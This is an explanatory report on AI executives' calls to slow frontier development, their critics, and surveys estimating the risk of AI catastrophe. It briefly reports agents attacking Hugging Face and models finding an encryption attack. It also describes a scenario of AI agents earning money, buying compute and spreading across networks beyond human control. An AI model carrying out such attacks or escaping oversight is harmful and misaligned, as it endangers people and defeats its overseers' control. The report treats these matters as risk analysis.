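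Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which would allow 26 generations a year in the same extreme case. Constantin reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next models from November to January, held back general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

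### Other companies, for and against

Sam Altman of OpenAI had also said, after the Hugging Face attack, that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he backed Amodei's call within hours and asked the UN Security Council for shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

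Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's outline. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They also argue that alignment might not be enough. Even if a system is perfectly aligned, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Most of the clergy and legislators who fear superintelligence worry instead that engineers will fail to align it.

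They suggest defining the limits in terms of perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text, and perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. If it typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity alone would be a weak basis for a law. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding it for completing tasks, which can make it far better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Constantin also points out that OpenAI doesn't propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

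Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction of Amodei's September essay. In November Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, VandeHei and Allen report, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, saw "no path forward without regulation". Supporting such a pact doesn't require supporting a ban, which Burnham's government rejects. Google was also pressing ahead with AI development. The day before Amodei's November essay, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI improving itself.

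Other firms disagree more openly. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, writes that Amodei and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. In July, companies signed a letter in favour of models that anyone can download and modify. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't sign, and that Amodei answered by warning about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, has long opposed rules of this kind. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, concluded in September that such forces were still pushing the industry to accelerate.

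### What the employees asked for

Employees spoke up before most of their bosses did. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, they warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but don't ask anyone to use it yet. They say the world now lacks that option because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

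SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, all employees of companies that build frontier models. The number passed 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and was 1,273 on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signers are a small part of the companies' combined workforce, but they include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders. Amodei is the only chief executive among the first twenty people the organisers list.

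Some signers wanted more than the letter asks for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. OpenAI as a company endorsed the letter more cautiously, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. VandeHei and Allen report that by late November some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely, and that many thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release.

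### Larger fears and smaller demands

The table compares the companies with the outsiders by the harm they name, how near they think it is and what they want done. Legislators differ so much among themselves that the table includes two of their proposals, the Sanders–Casar bill and a Senate draft. The Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

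| Speaker | Main harms | How likely or how near | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Domination, exclusion, autonomous weapons, loss of meaningful work | Many already present; no probabilities | A slower pace, wider participation, "disarmed" AI |
| Signers of the Statement on Superintelligence | Several, from lost jobs to extinction | No probability or date | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents |
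| Sanders and Casar | Loss of control, mass destruction | Near enough for an immediate pause | A permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison for offenders |
| Senate negotiators | Unsafe models | No probability or date | A duty of care and power to block models |
| Executives outside the industry | Cyberattacks, leaked data, poor investments | Now and in the next few years | Mostly better controls inside their own companies |
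| Dario Amodei | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | An attack on the whole internet perhaps possible within 6–12 months of September 2026 | A federal law with tests, waits and power to block training; no pause |
| Altman and Brockman | People losing control of the future, even to aligned AI | No date | Shared limits that loosen as safeguards improve |
| Company employees | AI research that accelerates out of control | Automated research "could be close" | Tools that would make a slowdown possible |

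The companies ask for less than Sanders, Bannon or Prince Harry do, and none of them proposes giving voters a veto. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't say how. Leo's objection to a few people choosing an AI's morality therefore applies to both November proposals. Amodei has said something similar. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January he called it "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to name AI companies as a risk, but did so because they control huge data centres and can influence millions of users.

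It seems odd that people who are more worried about AI should ask for weaker restrictions on it. Amodei would say that a modest law Congress might pass is worth more than a ban it won't, and that a halt in America would give China the lead. The second reason depends on his belief that a careful company can build very powerful AI safely. If nobody can control a superintelligence, as Alex Sobel argued in Britain, China would gain nothing by building one first. So Amodei and the supporters of a ban disagree mainly about whether careful developers can build such AI safely. The companies may also oppose a ban because they would lose a great deal of money if they stopped.

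### Marketing, capture and distraction

When a company warns that its product could end the world, it is also telling customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats and inflates the claims of the people selling a technology. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two colleagues, objected that it added to the hype about AI and drew attention away from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

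The charge that AI companies exaggerate what AI can do is much weaker now. METR's investigators examined the Hugging Face attack for themselves. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, VandeHei and Allen report, but it alarmed cryptographers enough for an emergency review group to form. When outsiders can check a claim, readers don't have to trust the company's motives. But nobody outside the companies can test Amodei's forecast about the internet in advance. The complaint about distraction also still has some merit, because a legislator who spends the year on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software.

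The charge of regulatory capture is more serious. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made it using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competitors. Andreessen said the heads of AI companies who ask for regulation were like the bootleggers. David Sacks made the same complaint about Amodei's November plan, calling its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

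Sacks is right that fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and risk assessments cost $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half of it on them, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting small firms. According to Lawfare, some of the proposals apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and a company at that threshold would spend 2%. Start-ups dispute that the exemption spares them, and a middle-sized rival would still spend a larger share of its revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI.

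Sacks also complains that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. But Amodei's proposal is about frontier models, so it wouldn't apply to most of these. The objection would be stronger if legislators also regulated smaller models, which some safety advocates want because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

Regulatory capture would be most plausible where a demand hurts Anthropic's competitors but not Anthropic. Amodei wants to keep American limits on chip exports to China. He also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Both demands may be good policy, but they protect Anthropic's lead. A wait before using new models for research would instead slow the leading developer most and give others time to catch up.

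Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, is suspicious of Amodei for reasons similar to Sacks's. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Sacks concludes that government should regulate less, but Karpf, who agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself. His argument holds even if Amodei is completely sincere. It is a stronger objection to the September plan, which began with a voluntary commitment, than to the November one, in which Amodei wrote that only a law could make every company comply.

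### What the warnings cost

The companies' defenders argue that the warnings have hurt the companies. A plaintiff can quote a chief executive's warning in court to show that the company foresaw the harm. The warnings have also made enemies in Washington, where lawmakers and White House officials regard AI leaders as a "monumental political liability", according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the November proposals outside Anthropic. Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after the September essay, so if the companies were using talk of catastrophe to win favourable rules, they had achieved little by then.

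On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that wanted a law might still sign, because a voluntary accord is better than nothing. But the accord also gave politicians an excuse not to pass a law, which would suit a company that only wanted to look responsible.

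The employees' letter is decent evidence of sincerity, because many people who work for AI companies own shares or options that could lose value if development slowed. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the signers asked only for tools, and those at Anthropic were agreeing with their boss. Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned in September.

Academics provide better evidence, since they don't profit when Anthropic sells more subscriptions. Stuart Russell has spent his career at a university, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The argument is also older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In February 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued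 existence, so he can't have invented the fear to sell ChatGPT. But he helped found OpenAI ten months later, which is a reason to doubt that belief in the danger makes people cautious.

A sincere belief can also serve the interests of the person who holds it. Amodei argues that a careful company can pull the others towards better practices. He acknowledges that this works best if that company is in the lead, although being in the lead also speeds up the field. Someone who believes this will conclude that what is good for Anthropic is usually good for the world. Amodei may be right, but he has strong reasons to want this to be true.

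### Lobbying, elections and the stock market

Lobbying records show that OpenAI has not always asked for the same things in private as in public. Altman toured the world in 2023 calling for AI regulation, but TIME found that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. That May, he asked a US Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks, arguing that the federal government should set such rules.

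Anthropic's record is more consistent but still mixed. It asked for changes that weakened the same California bill, including removing penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed a milder law that California passed in 2025. In February 2026, according to TIME, it dropped a promise to halt training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because rivals were racing ahead. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* then called for compulsory independent evaluation and for a federal law that would override state laws only on the safety matters it covered. By November Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop training before any harm occurred, a power his company had helped to keep out of the California bill.

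Lobbying spending is less informative, because American disclosure forms list the amounts and subjects but usually not which side a company took. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent more than $26 million.

Election spending is more revealing because the recipients have public positions. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman were among the main early donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund says it wants one national set of rules, but one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2026, Brockman signed OpenAI's call for limits. He may have changed his mind, or he may want only limits that the companies help to write. Anthropic gave $20 million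 in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is hard to explain if its warnings are only marketing, but it doesn't refute the charge of capture, because a company that wanted rules for its own benefit would support the same candidates.

Anthropic's securities filings should be more reliable than its chief executive's essays. In November the company told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. In the amended filing, it said it had based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. An admission like this is a warning, but it also gives investors a strong reason to buy the shares.

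The market's reaction to Amodei's November essay was just as ambiguous. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Reuters figures cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have expected regulation to protect Anthropic from competitors, or been relieved that the delay was only six weeks. One morning's price can't show which, but the rise suggests they didn't see the delay as much of a sacrifice.

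### How to tell the accounts apart

A call for regulation is weak evidence of sincerity, because a cynical chief executive might write the same essay as a sincere one. An action is better evidence the less likely a cynic would be to take it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sincere company in Anthropic's position would have a 50% chance of delaying its next model by six weeks, and a cynical one a 20% chance. A reader who began with even odds should then put the chance of sincerity at about 71% after seeing the delay. Someone who thinks the delay would do the company little harm would put the 50% and 20% figures closer together and learn less from it.

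Several tests would be harder for a company to pass if its warnings were insincere. A company that means its warnings should support a bill that hurts it more than its rivals, accept legal liability for harm its models cause, and let evaluators publish findings that embarrass it. When Congress is considering a bill that would let the government block training, the company should lobby for it, and keep lobbying even if the bill exempts smaller competitors. A company interested only in regulatory capture would support licences and audits but resist liability, and would lose interest in a bill that exempted start-ups. If the warnings were mainly marketing, we would expect companies to tone them down once they began to frighten customers.

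Anthropic faces an early test in January, when it plans to start training its next models. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety. Keeping that promise would be much stronger evidence that the company takes safety seriously if a competitor had just released a better model.

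## How likely is catastrophe? Researchers and officials compared

Most bishops, senators and business leaders who warn about AI rely on specialists, usually famous ones, whose opinions may not be typical of their profession. Surveys of the profession seem at first to contradict each other. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Eight months earlier, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) had reported that only 3% of AI researchers prioritised existential risk.

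### What comes to mind and what people agree to

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team tried automated methods but ended up sorting the thousands of answers by hand because this better captured the range of worries.

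An open question like this measures what comes to mind first, and this one allowed only one worry. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction but is almost certain that AI will fill elections with lies would probably write about the lies. A closed question measures whether people agree with an idea it supplies. Many nuclear engineers might name cost or waste as their biggest worry about their industry, but nearly all would say yes if asked whether a reactor needs protection against a meltdown.

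More than 3% of researchers may therefore take extinction seriously. But majority support for slowing down doesn't show that most researchers fear extinction, since supporters might want more time to deal with lost jobs or disinformation.

The UCL survey's closed questions show how much the format matters. About four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025). More than ten times as many researchers opposed full speed as named existential risk in the same survey. Still, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, and only 9% saw more risks.

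Researchers may also have changed their minds. The UCL team ran its survey in the summer of 2024, before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The survey Sandle describes appeared after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from events and how much from wording.

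The majority in Sandle's report also combines researchers who want to slow AI down with those who want to stop it. If 45% wanted to slow it and 10% wanted to stop it (invented figures), Pope Leo could claim the majority's support, but campaigners for a ban could not. The respondents may also be unrepresentative, because researchers who already have strong feelings about slowing AI are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

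*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The organisers asked 272 specialists in AI risk to choose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the most common choice got only about twice that.

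Another 21.6% chose "dangerous capabilities". MIT Sloan describes these as abilities such as self-improvement, autonomy and persuasion, which could cause mass harm through misuse or because a system's goals conflict with people's. Of the leading choices, this is the closest to loss of control, and its share is seven times the 3% in the UCL survey. But the two shares are not directly comparable, because the list reminded respondents of the risk, they could pick three, and many of them study such risks professionally.

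### Why one survey gives both 5% and 16%

The most quoted figure on researchers' fear of extinction comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

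A made-up example shows how the mean and median can be so far apart. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by five, 13.2%. If the most worried researcher changes 50% to 100%, the mean rises to 23.2% but the median stays at 5%. A mean three times the median, as in the real survey, suggests that a minority gave very high answers.

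Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority of researchers thought there was a 5% chance. This is a common misreading of the median, which means only that at least half said 5% or more and at least half said 5% or less, so few of them may have thought the chance was exactly 5%.

The mean is the risk you should expect a researcher picked at random to give you, but a few people who always write 90% can raise it a lot while hardly affecting the median. Neither is the true average, and quoting only one leaves out how much researchers disagree.

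In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

### How the wording changes the number

AI Impacts asked other researchers how likely it was that human *inability to control* future AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could do this, so the probability can't be higher than for AI advances in general. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. Psychologists know that people often find a specific story more believable than a general one that includes it, because they can picture the specific one. Depending on the version of the question, 38% to 51% of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction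 at 10% or more.

The answer format can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked members of the American public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages typically gave a few percent. Others saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "one in X". Their typical answer was below one in ten million. Most people have no settled number for such an event and work one out from cues in the questionnaire.

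Some surveys describe risk in words instead of numbers, which makes their results even harder to compare. IFLScience describes an earlier survey of language researchers in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war". Respondents may interpret "plausibly" differently, with one applying it to a 1% risk and another only to a 30% risk.

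"Doom" can also mean several things to the same person. In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published his estimates for several outcomes. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within those ten years, for instance through a war or a bad political settlement. A journalist could accurately have reported his estimate of doom as either 20% or 46%.

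### Objections to asking for a number

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom. For some, researchers had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not all of them accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without describing how it would happen.

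Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer van Erven. As Christiano's list shows, respondents who have to imagine the mechanism may each be answering a different question.

Grace has in turn criticised the UCL survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own, and notes that the UCL team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She isn't a neutral judge, but a response rate of 4% is a serious weakness. Even 15% leaves a lot of room for error. If every researcher who didn't reply to AI Impacts would have answered below 5%, the share answering 5% or above would fall from about half to 7.5%. Such uniform answers are unlikely, though, and Grace says her team took steps to attract people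 with no special interest in the subject.

People who choose to attend a discussion of existential risk can have very different views from AI researchers. When organisers put a version of the 2023 question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who attended. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly and asked people to choose a range, and AI had improved a lot since 2023.

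Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, concluded in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences or a theory that predicts what one would do. O'Donovan and colleagues also complain that surveys asking for probabilities hide the uncertainty and variety normal in science.

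The estimates are shaky, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify closing the whole field immediately. It also warns that a high estimate can be self-fulfilling, because people may hear that disaster is unavoidable when the speaker meant only that governments are unlikely to prevent it.

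A decision doesn't always need a precise probability. Lord Strasburger thinks people in aviation or the nuclear industry would refuse a 1% risk of extinction. Anyone who would refuse that risk should act the same way whether the true figure is 2% or 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still ask how anybody knows the figure isn't one in a million. The surveys can't answer that question, but they show that a large share of the people who build or study these systems don't think the risk is that low.

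### Slow progress and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute addressed part of the problem by describing the future it wanted forecasters to imagine. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it questioned a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Its paper *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would now mean more than 800 million deaths.

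In the slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The median expert also thought that AI would account for about two thirds of the century's total risk of catastrophe in the rapid scenario, with pandemics, nuclear war and everything else making up the rest.

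The forecasters agreed that fast AI progress is more dangerous because governments and societies have less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would follow a smaller disaster, which some expected to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before hundreds of millions of people could die. That expectation may explain why the experts gave a far higher probability, 62%, to a smaller AI-driven event by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

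The estimates depend heavily on which scenario is more accurate, and 2026 has looked more like the rapid one, at least for mental work. Organising an attack on another company goes beyond an assistant's role, and Anthropic has told investors that it expects AI to speed up its research dramatically. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave about a 9% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave about 2%. An AI reached it in July 2025. This record is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight, but it doesn't show that forecasters misjudge how dangerous rapid progress would be.

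### What 111 national security practitioners said

Officials and researchers see different evidence, and some officials would have to respond to a catastrophe. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Most were current or former civilian officials and military officers, and 87% had served in the US government.

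The most quoted result is that 61% of the practitioners put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. To get this figure, the researchers asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also asked what level of catastrophic risk would be tolerable in exchange for leading the world in AI, given the wealth and power this would bring. The practitioners answered both questions by choosing a range, such as 1% to under 5%.

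Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. About 25 of them chose a higher range for the actual risk than for the acceptable one, 9 chose the same range and 22 chose a lower one. The 61% combines the first two groups, or 34 people. But people who chose the same range twice may find the risk acceptable, for example if they put the risk at 2% and the limit at 4%. Only the first group, 45% of the 56, clearly thought the risk was too high. The 34 people are also less than a third of the full sample, so the survey's foreword overstates the result when it attributes this view to "a majority of respondents".

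The practitioners differed greatly on the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, while 12% set it at 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili reports that respondents' median estimate was 33% for AI operating outside human control within ten years. Tkeshelashvili describes them as "very confident" that this will happen, but someone who gives a 33% estimate thinks it is twice as likely not to happen. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, which suggests that respondents had different events in mind. "Outside human control" could describe an agent that runs loose on the internet for a weekend or a machine that has permanently taken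 over the world.

The table shows how much the answers depend on the event.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2050 | Median 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
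| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | Security practitioners | Extinction within 50 years | Most said below 1% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | Security practitioners | More than 10 million deaths before 2050 | 26% said 10% or more; most gave lower figures |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | Security practitioners | AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |

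The security practitioners seem less worried about extinction than AI researchers were three years earlier. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts set no deadline in its main question, counted disempowerment as well as extinction, and let people write any number. The practitioners chose from ranges that included very low ones, which may have lowered some answers.

These officials are an unusual group. The institute invited 350 people, mostly through its professional networks, and paid each participant $150. Of the participants, 85% work on the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI an important issue may be overrepresented. But they stopped collecting answers on 15 July, six days before OpenAI's public account of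 the attack on Hugging Face, so the practitioners would probably give higher figures today.

When respondents were asked for the three greatest threats from AI to American security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as for biological or cyber weapons, and 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. While 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, only 56% wanted to ban AI that kills without human authorisation, as Pope Francis and the World Council of Churches have both requested.

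Much less is known about legislators. Of the practitioners with government experience, 17% had worked in Congress or one of its support agencies, about 16 people, too few to analyse separately. ControlAI's list of supporters in the British Parliament is longer, but a politician who signs a campaign statement isn't giving a probability. The warning García Martínez received about the word "extinction" suggests that some legislators may also be more worried than they admit.

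### Foreign-policy experts and the people in charge

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts how they expected AI and its governance to look in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expected regulators, courts and other national institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 80% expected its governance to be fragmented. These institutions would have to prevent a catastrophe, but Brandt and Segal report no estimate of how likely one is.

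More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change, but these experts doubted that governments could act quickly on such a warning. Their doubt conflicts with the hope of some on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that a smaller disaster would prompt protection in time. Almost 70% also expected AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035, and regulatory capture was among their main worries. They considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules.

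Officials can oppose a slowdown without thinking the danger is small. When researchers' warnings multiplied in September 2026, the US Treasury answered "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is a claim about what China would do, so a survey of AI researchers could not confirm or refute it.

### The researchers that outsiders quote

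Most of the researchers whom politicians and clergy quote are more worried than the median researcher. Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Leo Gao of OpenAI has compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, Axios reports.

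Others use words instead of numbers, as Christiano did in September when he described a "meaningful risk" of losing control. Dean Ball, who had criticised the Statement on Superintelligence for lacking a plan, now works at OpenAI and considers a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act", Axios reports. Ball imagines AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. This is a notable change of tone for a critic of the campaigners, but "entirely possible" could mean almost any probability above zero.

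Sceptics are just as far below the median. Yann LeCun has put the chance of extinction below 0.01%, less than the risk from an asteroid. He expects engineers to design any superintelligent systems to be controllable. In June 2026, critics doubted Anthropic's claim that AI might soon build its own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, whom Semafor cites among the doubters, worries that people who leave choices to AI will slowly lose the ability to judge for themselves. His concern is close to Pope Leo's, and it could come true even if LeCun is right about extinction and control.

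### Which outsiders go further than the researchers

About half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. That is easily enough to make the risk a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so the one-sentence statement that called for this in 2023 was moderate by the researchers' standards.

Paul Tudor Jones went well beyond most specialists when he agreed that there was a 10% chance of AI killing half of humanity within 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 5% chance, and only if progress was rapid, of a catastrophe by 2050 that might be a fifth as deadly. Jacob Coxon warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but the same experts gave at most a 1% chance of a far smaller catastrophe by 2030. One can reasonably call that risk intolerable, but many people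 who read his post probably took "could" to mean something much more likely.

The demand to prohibit superintelligence probably also goes further than most researchers would. More than half of them may want to slow down or stop, but some of those want only to slow down. Sanders and Casar go further still by making their ban permanent, whereas researchers who want to stop until the systems are safe would want to resume afterwards.

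Pope Leo's request for a slower pace and his choice of harms are both close to the majority position. The 272 specialists in the Delphi study ranked the centralisation of power second and disinformation third among their worries, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers rank the risks in much the same way as the public does. Pope Leo and business leaders outside the industry say little about loss of control compared with many specialists, but those business leaders share the specialists' top worry, cyberattacks.

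President Trump's dismissal of the warnings as "things that won't happen" is the weakest of the officials' positions. He could defend his policy by saying that the risk is small and worth taking, as some security practitioners believe, but few specialists would say that it is zero. The 58% of chief executives who told Jeffrey Sonnenfeld in 2023 that AI could never destroy humanity claimed more certainty than LeCun does.

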